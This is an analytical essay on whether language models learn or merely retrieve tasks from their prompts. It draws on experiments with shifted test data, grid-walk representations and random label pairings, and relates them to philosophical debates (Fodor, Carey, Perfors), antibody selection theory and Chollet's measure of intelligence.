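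Accuracy also differed by up to 31 percentage points between tasks that de Wynter regards as closely related. The largest gap was between pattern matching and solving mazes. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can in principle do both, and de Wynter argues that a general solver for such tasks should do well on all of them. But these tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. An automaton needs seven states to look for "abcabb" and vastly more to keep track of a maze's layout. Reversal and stack, which require a machine with additional memory, differed by 12 points. An ordinary learner would also find some of these tasks harder than others, so the gaps are weak evidence against learning.

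### Why accuracy fell on the shifted tests

De Wynter made five test sets for each task. One came from the same random program as the examples. For the other four, de Wynter changed the program's probabilities by increasing amounts, up to 0.85. Accuracy fell as the test data became less like the examples.

A line fitted through the five results sloped downwards for every main prompt style, by −1.4 for chain of thought and between −0.4 and −0.5 for the others. The spread of the results suggests that these slopes are in percentage points per test set. If so, accuracy fell over the whole range by about 6 points with chain of thought and about 2 points with the other styles. The largest fall, for GPT-4o with chain of thought, would be about 11 points. De Wynter singles out chain of thought and automatically optimised prompts as the most fragile, but on these averages accuracy fell no faster with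 optimised prompts than with plain descriptions.

The shifted questions were usually longer as well as different. Pattern-matching strings grew from an average of 40 characters to 179, and reversal strings from 86 to 567. A person who knows how to reverse a string will make more mistakes on a longer one, so falling accuracy does not mean that a model had the wrong rule.

The limit on answer length also put chain of thought at a disadvantage. The worked examples for pattern matching go through the string one character at a time, using at least 14 words for each. De Wynter capped answers at 1,024 tokens, enough for about 70 characters at that rate. A model that followed the examples faithfully would therefore have run out of space on most of the longest strings before giving an answer, and de Wynter scored any answer in the wrong format as an error. When de Wynter left such answers out, chain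 of thought's sensitivity to shift became hard to see. Leaving them out introduces its own bias, because it drops the questions on which a model got lost, but the length limit may still explain a large part of the measured fall.

The standard methods also did worse on shifted data in every task except parity, where the strings stayed about the same length. A decision tree trained from scratch on 2,000 examples has no pretraining from which to retrieve a rule, so failure under shift isn't enough to show that a language model is retrieving.

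An ideal learner can also fail when the examples fit several rules. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) describe a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the United States. Tokyo and Paris are each their country's capital and largest city, so the answer could be Washington or New York. They tested the same problem by having Qwen3 models match countries with sports. The larger model, with 235 billion parameters, got 20% right with eight demonstrations that fitted several rules and 60% with eight that pointed clearly to one.

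De Wynter's experiments therefore give better evidence about how much these models depended on their prompts than about whether they learned. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and they don't include reasoning models because nobody outside the companies can control how those models reason. De Wynter expects reasoning models to score higher but still struggle with complex tasks and shifted data, a prediction these experiments cannot test.

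### Carrying out a task that has zero prior probability

A selector can't choose a task outside the support, however many demonstrations it sees, because that task has a prior of zero. Tong and colleagues argue that a model can still carry out such a task by following a plan in which every step is a stored task.

Li and colleagues' structured task selection also combines stored tasks, but there the model has to find the combination itself. Tong and colleagues assume that someone supplies the plan. The model is run once for each step, with an instruction, N demonstrations of that step and the result of the step before. For a plan with K steps, they bound the error by

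$$\text{error}\;\le\;\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\beta_k\,e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k(N)\Big]$$

αₖ measures how strongly each demonstration favours the right task over other tasks at step k. βₖ covers everything that doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, such as a low prior for that step. εₖ is the difference between the real model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and extra demonstrations need not reduce it.

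Suppose a plan has five steps, with every β equal to 1 and every ε equal to 0.01. If every α is 0.5, ten demonstrations limit the error to about 5 × 0.007 + 5 × 0.01, or 8%. If one step has an α of only 0.1, because its demonstrations fit several tasks, the limit rises to about 44%. Fifty demonstrations lower the limit to about 6%, but no number of demonstrations can lower it below 5%. One poorly identified step can therefore make a whole plan unreliable, and every extra step adds some error.

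Tong and colleagues illustrated this with addition in Llama 3.2 3B, which could already add numbers of up to five digits. They fine-tuned it on 20,000 six-digit sums and treated seven-digit addition as the new task. One plan used only operations they had trained the model on: six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by ten and a final step that combined the results. For example, to add 4,823,517 and 2,641,308, the model could add 482,351 and 264,130 to get 746,481, multiply by ten, add 7 and 8 to get 15, and combine these into 7,464,825. Another plan required seven-digit additions along the way, which the model could not do reliably.

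The model's confidence in the correct result was steadier from step to step when the plan used the trained operations. When the plan needed seven-digit additions, the model did worse than when it answered directly. The comparison supports the advice to build plans from familiar steps, but it is a weak test of the theory. Tong and colleagues had given the model 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the better plan and none for the seven-digit additions, so almost any account of language models would predict the result.

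The argument makes success on a new task harder to interpret. A model that sums seven-digit numbers it could not sum directly may have applied old mappings in a new order rather than learned a new mapping from its demonstrations. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that no short sequence of the model's existing skills produces the answer, or prevent the model from writing down intermediate results.

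### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar instructions

Tong and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar tasks from unfamiliar instructions for a familiar task. For example, a speaker of Indian English may write "please revert" to ask for a reply, while a model trained on a lot of code associates "revert" with undoing a change. The training distribution covers writing replies, but the model may never have seen the task under that name.

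A calculation shows why consistency matters. Suppose a misleading instruction makes a rival task 1,000 times more likely than the intended one, and each demonstration then favours the intended task by a factor of 10. Three demonstrations bring the odds back to even, and six make the intended task 1,000 times more likely than the rival. Now suppose instead that every demonstration comes with a misleading instruction that favours the rival by a factor of 8. Each demonstration then shifts the odds toward the intended task by a factor of only 1.25, so it takes 31 of them to get from even odds to 1,000 to 1. If each instruction favoured the rival by a factor of more than 10, extra demonstrations would shift the odds toward the rival.

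Applied strictly, Bayes' rule eliminates the intended task if an instruction has zero probability under that task. Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model treats an unseen instruction much as it treats similar ones it has seen. This assumption is plausible for a neural network, but pretraining data alone do not determine how far it holds.

The prediction was tested on the larger Qwen3 model with up to 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition. When every demonstration used "×" but gave the sum, the model's answer varied at first but stabilized as demonstrations accumulated. When each demonstration used "×", "/" or "−" at random, the answer kept changing even with long prompts. The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from a single sum with a fixed answer, and no one can confirm that these symbols had zero probability in pretraining.

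### Using a layout learned from the prompt

Whatever a model acquires from its prompt, it may be able to use it in only one way. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with arbitrary words arranged on a hidden grid. A smaller version of such a grid might look like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | river | coin |
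| bread | piano | cloud |
| shoe | garden | tiger |

The prompt contains only a random walk between neighbouring words on the grid, such as "lamp river piano bread shoe garden". Earlier researchers had found that as the walk gets longer, the model's representations of the words increasingly mirror the grid, with neighbouring words closer together. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four open models, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They assigned the words to positions at random, so the layout cannot have come from pretraining.

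Their first test was to predict a valid next word. The models did this reliably when the walk began their own reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply. The representations mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases, which suggests that the models had the information but could not use it after a short interruption.

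A harder test, called adaptive world modelling, followed the walk with examples of a rule about positions. In the small grid above, the examples might pair "lamp" with "shoe" and "river" with "garden", and the question might be "coin". The right answer is "tiger", two steps down from "coin". The two words in a pair never appear next to each other in the walk, so the model needs the layout to find the rule. Lepori and colleagues usually gave ten examples and asked about a word that was not among them.

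The open models did badly, and their best results on grids were about 40%, on the 16-word version. On that version, choosing at random among the words seen next to the given word would score 33% on rules that move only one step. Models did much better when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, and some exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. They could therefore often learn the rule from the examples, so the main difficulty was using the layout they had picked up from the walk. The words' representations also mirrored the grid less well in the examples than in the walk.

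Lepori and colleagues conclude that structure picked up in context is "largely inert" in open models. They then gave the harder test, with much longer walks, to four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models often did much better than the open ones when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models reached the top score when the prompt described the grid, so they could apply the rule.

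Written reasoning should help here, because a model can write out the grid and then consult it, but the evidence is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when Lepori and colleagues limited it to 128 tokens of reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning at all, and the researchers can't fully explain why. The models scored higher when told the grid's size and that the examples map one position to another, but they still fell short of the maximum.

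These results are hard to square with a simple reading of Tong and colleagues' bound. Gemini could apply the rule to a grid in the prompt, and it could usually tell that a walk came from a grid of a certain size, so one might expect it to do both together with slightly more error. But the test of whether Gemini recognised the grid behind a walk was lenient, because it accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if the words were in the wrong places. The prompts also didn't give the models a plan. Telling the model to write out the whole grid, locate the words in the examples, and then apply the rule would show which step fails.

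The textbook definition of learning only requires good performance on the task that the examples illustrate, and a model that continues the walk correctly meets that standard. Lepori and colleagues use a stricter standard, closer to what people mean when they say that someone has learned their way around a town. By that standard, the open models they tested learned very little from the walk. The case against the reasoning models is weaker, because they partly succeeded on lines and because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

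## Whether the distinction survives when pretraining covers almost everything

The tests described so far all assume that a model has stored some tasks and not others. But developers now pretrain models on a large share of online text, so most tasks could have appeared in the training data in some form. Some researchers conclude that the dispute has no substance, because "learning" and "retrieval" are two names for the same calculation.

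### Why fitting a line can count as selection

*Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* explains that biologists describe natural selection with the same equation as Bayes' rule. A type's share of the population corresponds to a candidate's prior, its fitness to the probability that the candidate gives to the data, and its share of the next generation to the posterior. In the earlier example with swapped labels, "reversed sentiment" starts as one individual in a thousand, and for each swapped label, an individual of this type leaves 19 times as many offspring as an individual of any other type. Selection cannot add a type that is missing from the first generation. New types come from mutation, which *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* matches to a step of inference separate from Bayes'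 rule.

By this description, ridge regression also selects, but from a continuum of slopes instead of a short list. Selection doesn't become learning at any particular number of candidates.

A prior can even cover every task that a computer program could carry out. One standard choice halves a program's weight with each extra bit of length. Suppose the true yes-or-no rule needs a program 200 bits longer than a rival rule that agrees with it on half of all inputs. If labels match the true rule 95% of the time, each example supplies about 1.9 bits of evidence for it on average, so about 105 examples make up for its lower prior weight. Because every computable task has a nonzero prior here, any success would count as selection, and the selection view would no longer rule anything out.

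Whether material is stored or supplied also depends on a practical decision. A developer can train a model on a software manual, or a user can paste the same manual into the prompt. The manual changes the model's predictions either way, but on the usual definitions the model retrieves its answers if it was trained on the manual and may have learned them if the manual was in the prompt.

### Adaptation as a consequence of next-token training

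A more recent argument starts from how developers train language models. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, hold that adapting to context is an unavoidable result of predicting text well and not an exotic extra ability. The training loss on a sequence is the sum of the model's errors at each position. For a model that predicts as well as possible, the error at position ℓ equals h_ℓ, the average uncertainty that remains once the model has seen the earlier tokens:

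$$\min_\theta \mathcal L=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}h_\ell,\qquad h_{\ell+1}\le h_\ell$$

The inequality holds when the statistics of the text don't depend on position, because an extra token of context cannot, on average, make the next token harder to predict. A well-trained model must therefore predict better as the context grows, if the context is informative. If every sequence consisted of flips of the same biased coin, earlier flips would carry no information about later ones, and the loss would stay flat.

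Adaptation matters more when the training text comes from several sources and each document comes from only one. Riechers and colleagues illustrate this with a toy collection in which half the sequences mention "Mr. Dursley" and half mention "Mr. Wonka". A transformer trained on it gives both names substantial probability after the first "Mr." in a sequence, but after each later "Mr." it strongly predicts the name that has already appeared. A recurrent network trained on the same data learned to do this too.

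In another experiment, each sequence was a series of flips of one coin from a bag of N coins, whose chances of heads were evenly spaced between 0 and 1. With three coins, the chances are 25%, 50% and 75%. If the prompt's coin is fair, the ideal predictor starts with a loss of exactly 1 bit. After one flip it gives more weight to a biased coin, and its expected loss rises to 1.02 bits. With very many coins, it rises to 1.08 bits. The transformers' losses followed the predicted curves, so performance on the same fair coin depends on which other coins were in the training data.

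With three coins, the extra loss on the fair coin eventually shrinks exponentially. As the number of coins grows, the average extra loss after ℓ flips approaches 1/(2ℓ). Earlier sections treated the exponential curve as typical of selection and the 1/N curve as typical of estimation. Here a single formula produces both, and adding coins to the bag gradually changes one into the other. Someone could fairly object that the distinction is ill-formed, because no single added coin seems to turn selection into learning.

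One reply is that the curves depend on prompt length as well as bag size. After ℓ flips of a fair coin, the observed share of heads is typically off by 0.5/√ℓ. This error shrinks to the gap between neighbouring coins' biases after four flips if the bag holds three coins, and after 2,500 flips if it holds 99. With prompts of a few hundred flips, the predictor with three coins has therefore stopped improving, while the one with 99 has not. The boundary between retrieval and learning is gradual, but some cases still fall clearly on each side.

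As Riechers and colleagues state, the theory also covers only prompts from the same distribution as the training data. If a prompt mentions "Mr. Zorbel", a name that neither source in the toy collection produces, Bayes' rule over the two sources would divide zero by zero. A model might still predict "Zorbel" after the next "Mr." if it has formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Riechers and colleagues expect such heads to generalise beyond the training data but leave the question for future work. Two models equally good on the training distribution could therefore make different predictions for this prompt, and the dispute between selection and learning is largely about cases like this.

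### Fodor's argument that concepts cannot be learned

Philosophers debated the same problem in people long before language models existed. In 1975 Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued that learning a new concept is impossible. As Cain explains in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, Fodor took learning a concept to mean forming and confirming a correct hypothesis about its content. To learn what "carburettor" means, someone has to test a guess such as "it applies to carburettors". But nobody can frame that guess without already being able to think about carburettors, so testing it can only show which concept the word expresses.

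Fodor at first made an exception for concepts that people can build out of others, but he thought that most concepts with a single word of their own are not built this way. He concluded that these concepts are innate, though they need not be present at birth, because an experience can trigger them. Triggering is a brute causal process, so the experience need not be evidence about the concept, as it would be in learning. Fodor accepted that these concepts are innate because he saw no alternative to the account of learning as induction, which presupposes a stock of hypotheses. He called that account "the only one we've got", in a passage quoted in *fodor on concepts* (2013).

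The selection view of in-context learning has the same structure. Stored tasks correspond to innate concepts, and demonstrations only show which one applies. Structured task selection corresponds to Fodor's exception for complex concepts. But demonstrations are evidence about the task, so even a pure selector does more than Fodor's triggering. In his terms, it learns which task the user wants, which is a fact, but gains no concept.

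Fodor later gave up the claim that nearly all such concepts are innate, but by 2008 he held that the very idea of learning a concept, even a complex one, is confused. Cowie observes in *Mad Dog Nativism* that when Fodor retracted his nativism, his arguments against learning concepts from experience were still unanswered. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, also judged the earlier replies inadequate, mainly because they accepted too much of how Fodor set up the problem. Replies are still appearing, including Rule's *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025).

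### Carey on bootstrapping and Perfors on possible hypotheses

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's conclusion based on how children develop. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), she argues that children start with rich innate concepts but later develop radically different systems of concepts. One process that produces this change is "Quinean bootstrapping", named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her best-known example is counting. Young children recite "one, two, three, four" as a list before they know what most of the words mean. They learn the meanings of the first few separately, then notice that each next word in the list means one more object. This lets them represent exactly seven for the first time.

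In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), Carey argues that nobody could build concepts such as "cause", "good" or "seven" out of perceptual features alone. If she is right about counting, children come to have thoughts that no combination of their earlier concepts could express.

Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, replies that bootstrapping and analogy may explain how a concept comes to show in a child's behaviour, but that they presuppose the expressive power they are meant to create. Carey answers that learning can increase expressive power. For a frozen language model, Rey is right almost by definition. The weights fix how the model responds to every possible prompt, so no prompt can add to what it can do. Unlike the weights of a prompted model, a child's brain changes physically as the child learns to count.

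Amy Perfors, a cognitive scientist, accepts this kind of point but denies that it matters much. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, separates the latent hypothesis space, everything a learner could represent, from the explicit hypothesis space, everything it is considering. She compares the learner to an English typewriter with unlimited paper. The latent space contains every document someone could type on it, including *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian. The explicit space contains the pages typed so far. Someone can read, edit or burn only the typed pages, so a play that has been typed is really different from one that could be typed.

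Perfors takes learning to be the whole process of generating and testing hypotheses, which moves some of them from the latent space into the explicit one. Learning never adds anything to the latent space, and she considers it incoherent to demand that it should. She argues that any explanation of how a new hypothesis got in would have to describe a process, and that process would define a larger latent space that already contained the hypothesis. Without such a process, the hypothesis would have appeared at random. She concludes that Fodor's point is "true but trivial".

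This also seems to be the right reply to the argument from Bayes' rule. If every possible learner selects from its latent space, then calling a language model a selector in this sense doesn't distinguish it from a scientist or a child. The useful comparison is between candidates that the model can use immediately and candidates that it has to construct from the demonstrations. Perfors's distinction makes the question coherent, but the question is still hard to answer because she gives no test for telling the two kinds of candidate apart in a neural network, where nobody can simply read off which hypotheses are under consideration.

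### Antibodies and selection without a stored list

Immunologists once faced a similar choice, which they were able to settle by experiment. The body can make antibodies that fit substances no animal has ever met, including artificial ones. According to the template theory, the foreign substance acted as a mould that shaped the antibody. In *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955), Niels Jerne proposed instead that the body already has some antibodies that fit, and that the substance selects them for copying. Cziko (1995), in *The Immune System*, lists findings that the template theory could not explain, such as the much faster response to a second exposure, even though the body has by then destroyed the supposed moulds.

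According to Today in Science History's *Niels K. Jerne Quotes*, Jerne compared his theory to Plato's *Meno* because Socrates argues there that learning is recollection. In a 1967 passage, which Cziko reproduces in *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, Jerne listed cases where biologists had replaced a theory of instruction with one of selection, including evolution and bacterial resistance. He then raised the same possibility for the brain and wrote that "perhaps learning is not learning either".

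Later immunology makes this a weaker precedent for retrieval than it appears. A person can make more than 100 million different antibodies but has only about 20,000 genes, so there cannot be a separate inherited gene for each antibody. In 1976 Susumu Tonegawa found that people inherit antibody genes in fragments, which developing cells shuffle and join, adding random pieces of DNA at the joins. For example, 80 fragments (50 of one kind, 25 of another and five of a third) can form 6,250 genes. Random mutation then refines the antibodies that fit best.

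So the body selects from candidates that it has just made. Cziko accuses Fodor and others of leaving out the making of candidates when they argue that selection implies innate knowledge. He points out that *Macbeth* consists of about 35 different typographic characters, and that knowing them tells a reader nothing about the play. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* makes a similar criticism of early selectionist theories of the brain, which had only one round of variation and selection, whereas evolution has many.

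The analogy with language models is limited because variation in Cziko's account is blind, and the experiments on demonstrations give no evidence that a forward pass generates random candidates and keeps the ones that fit. A reasoning model that writes out possible rules and checks each one against the examples comes closer to that process. But the immunologists ruled out a list by comparing the number of antibodies with the number of genes, and that method works for any system with a known storage capacity.

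### Counting the ways to pair 20 items with 20 labels

If 20 familiar words are paired at random with 20 made-up labels, one label per word, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible pairings. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The table compares that capacity with the space needed to list every pairing.

| Words and labels | Possible pairings | Bits needed for each | Bits needed for the full list | Size of the list relative to the weights |
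|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 22 | 7.9 × 10⁷ | 0.0005% |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 40 | 5.3 × 10¹³ | 3.3 times |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 9.3 million times |

Even at one bit per pairing, the model's weights could store only about one in 150,000 of the possible pairings of 20 words with labels. A training set of 100 trillion tokens that contained nothing but different pairings, at 40 tokens each, would include only about one in a million. If a model shown a freshly drawn pairing then labels all 20 words correctly, it almost certainly did not retrieve that pairing from a stored list.

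Partial success is less conclusive. The weights could hold about 260 billion pairings at 61 bits each, and if those were random, the one closest to a new pairing would usually match it on about 14 of the 20 words. A model could therefore in principle score 70% by picking the nearest stored pairing, although the list would leave no room in its weights for English. Longer pairings make a stricter test, because with 40 words the closest stored pairing would match only 13 or 14, about a third.

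By this standard, Li and colleagues' DBpedia result, in which LLaMA2-70B averaged 60% on random replacements for 14 labels, is too weak to exclude a list by counting alone. A list is implausible there for other reasons, but the argument from capacity needs more labels or higher accuracy.

The argument is compatible with the model storing a set of parts. There are only 400 ways to match one of the 20 words with one of the 20 labels, and a model could easily have some representation of all 400. Any complete pairing combines 20 of these matches. The immune system also combines parts, which is why it needs so few genes, and structured task selection would predict the same in a model. But because the parts are the same for every pairing, they don't determine which of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings applies. Specifying one takes 61 bits, which the model can get only from the prompt.

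### Is the routine for reading the prompt also stored?

The earlier reply that relabelling is a stored task applies here too. The model may have stored a routine that finds the word earlier in the prompt and copies the label next to it, with the word-label pairing as part of the routine's input. An induction head does almost exactly this, so the reply is true but incomplete.

But the reply would make all learning count as retrieval, because every learner needs some procedure that it did not learn from the present data. When developers train a network from scratch, they write the code for gradient descent beforehand, so by the same reasoning the network only "retrieves" gradient descent and applies it to a very long input. Min's proposal to reserve "learning" for weight updates would not avoid this problem, because the update rule is also there from the start. A standard that classifies every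 case as retrieval can't help anyone predict what a model will do with an unfamiliar prompt.

The routine and the pairing also have different origins, and experiments can separate them. If researchers reshuffle the labels in the prompt, the model's answers should change to match while the routine stays the same. It is reasonable to say that the model retrieved the routine and acquired the pairing, much as someone looking up a number in an unfamiliar phone book uses an old skill to find new information.

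The phone book does suggest a more serious worry, which is that the model takes its answer from the prompt without forming a general rule, much as a program might copy the label of the nearest example. Psychologists have long called memorising arbitrary pairs "learning", but the model can answer only about words whose labels are in the prompt.

A random pairing cannot test for more than that, because it contains almost nothing to generalise. If the prompt shows 19 of the 20 pairs and asks about the last word, a learner that assumes no two words share a label can find the answer by elimination. With 18 pairs shown, it can only guess between two labels, and without the assumption it has no reason to prefer any label. An arbitrary mapping guarantees that the information came from the prompt, but a learner can extend a mapping to new inputs only if the mapping has some structure that the learner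 expects.

A single task can involve both learning and retrieval. Researchers could assign 20 made-up labels to 20 topics, show a model a few short labelled texts on each topic, and ask for the label of a new text. The model would have to get the 61 bits that specify the pairing from the prompt, but it would rely on pretraining to recognise the new text's topic. With Garg and colleagues' linear functions, pretraining supplied only the linear form, and the prompt supplied the coefficients. Neither "learned" nor "retrieved" describes the whole performance in either task, but each part of the performance is clearly one or the other.

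### What undisclosed training data prevent researchers from checking

The developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether a task was new to the model. OLMo, which appears in several of the experiments described earlier, is an exception because researchers can search its training text.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using random pairings. If they randomly pair 20 words after the model's training ends, the chance that the same pairing was in the training text is negligible, whatever the text contained.

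But the guarantee applies only to the particular pairing. The model has very probably seen many tasks of the same type, such as codebooks, glossaries and puzzles with invented words. Developers may also have trained it, without disclosing this, on millions of generated tasks with random labels, as symbol tuning does on a smaller scale. As with the models fine-tuned on invented contexts, a high score would then be little evidence of how the model handles kinds of task it has never practised.

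Perfors' hierarchy of hypothesis spaces helps explain why researchers cannot just look for a wholly unfamiliar kind of task. She points out that an English typewriter is one of many possible machines for producing documents, and a Cyrillic typewriter is another. A document can be new for the English typewriter and familiar for the Cyrillic one. Similarly, a pairing can be new to a model that is familiar with random pairings, and an invented cipher can be new to a model that is familiar with ciphers. The top of the hierarchy is something like "any rule that relates inputs to outputs", where nothing is new. Researchers who call a task novel therefore need to specify the level, and without the training data they can usually support the claim only at the lowest level.

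Without this information, neither advocates of learning nor advocates of retrieval can show whether a type of task appeared in pretraining. The private messages Kossen and colleagues used nearly solve this problem for the specific relationship between author and text, but it is still unclear how much practice the models had had at identifying authors.

### Measuring degrees of learning

If the boundary is gradual and has several levels, measuring adaptation may be more useful than classifying it as learning or retrieval. Perfors proposes asking how large a learner's built-in hypothesis space is, how strongly the prior favours some hypotheses over others, and how easily the learner can search the space, rather than whether the learner has such a space at all. A model that compares two sentiment rules has far more built in than one that compares every possible linear rule. She adds that such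 comparisons are hard when the prior is implicit in an architecture or a learning rule, as it is in language models.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a broader measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. In simplified form, for a task on which the system reaches the required level of skill, the measure is

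$$\text{efficiency}\;\sim\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are anything relevant to the task that the system already has, experience is the relevant information it receives while learning, and generalisation difficulty is higher when a solution that merely fits the training situations would fail on the test. The full version averages this over tasks, weighted by importance.

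The measure works well on the cases that best support the selection view. A model that already stores ordinary and reversed sentiment needs very few demonstrations to switch to swapped labels, so its experience is small. It would still get little credit for the switch, because its priors contain almost all of the solution and the test reviews require little beyond them. Fine-tuning on symbol labels would raise a model's score on new symbols, but it would also add to its priors, so the gain in accuracy would not automatically count as a gain in efficiency.

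Chollet's formula is hard to calculate because its terms are defined through the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general method can compute. The priors of a pretrained language model also depend on training text that outsiders usually can't see. Chollet tried to control for priors in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few worked examples and its own rule, and solving it is supposed to require only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry. This works as long as test-takers have similar priors. A developer who trains a model on many similar puzzles changes its priors, even if the test puzzles stay secret.

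Measuring information in bits, as in the earlier comparison of selection and estimation, is less ambitious but easier. For a randomly drawn task, researchers know how many bits are needed to specify it, and they can estimate, without seeing the model's training data, how many it must have taken from the prompt. But the count is the same whether the model copies 61 bits of labels or infers 61 bits of coefficients and uses them on new inputs. Chollet's generalisation difficulty is meant to capture that difference. A practical substitute would be to report the bits together with accuracy on inputs not in the prompt, and to state which features of the task the model could have been trained on.
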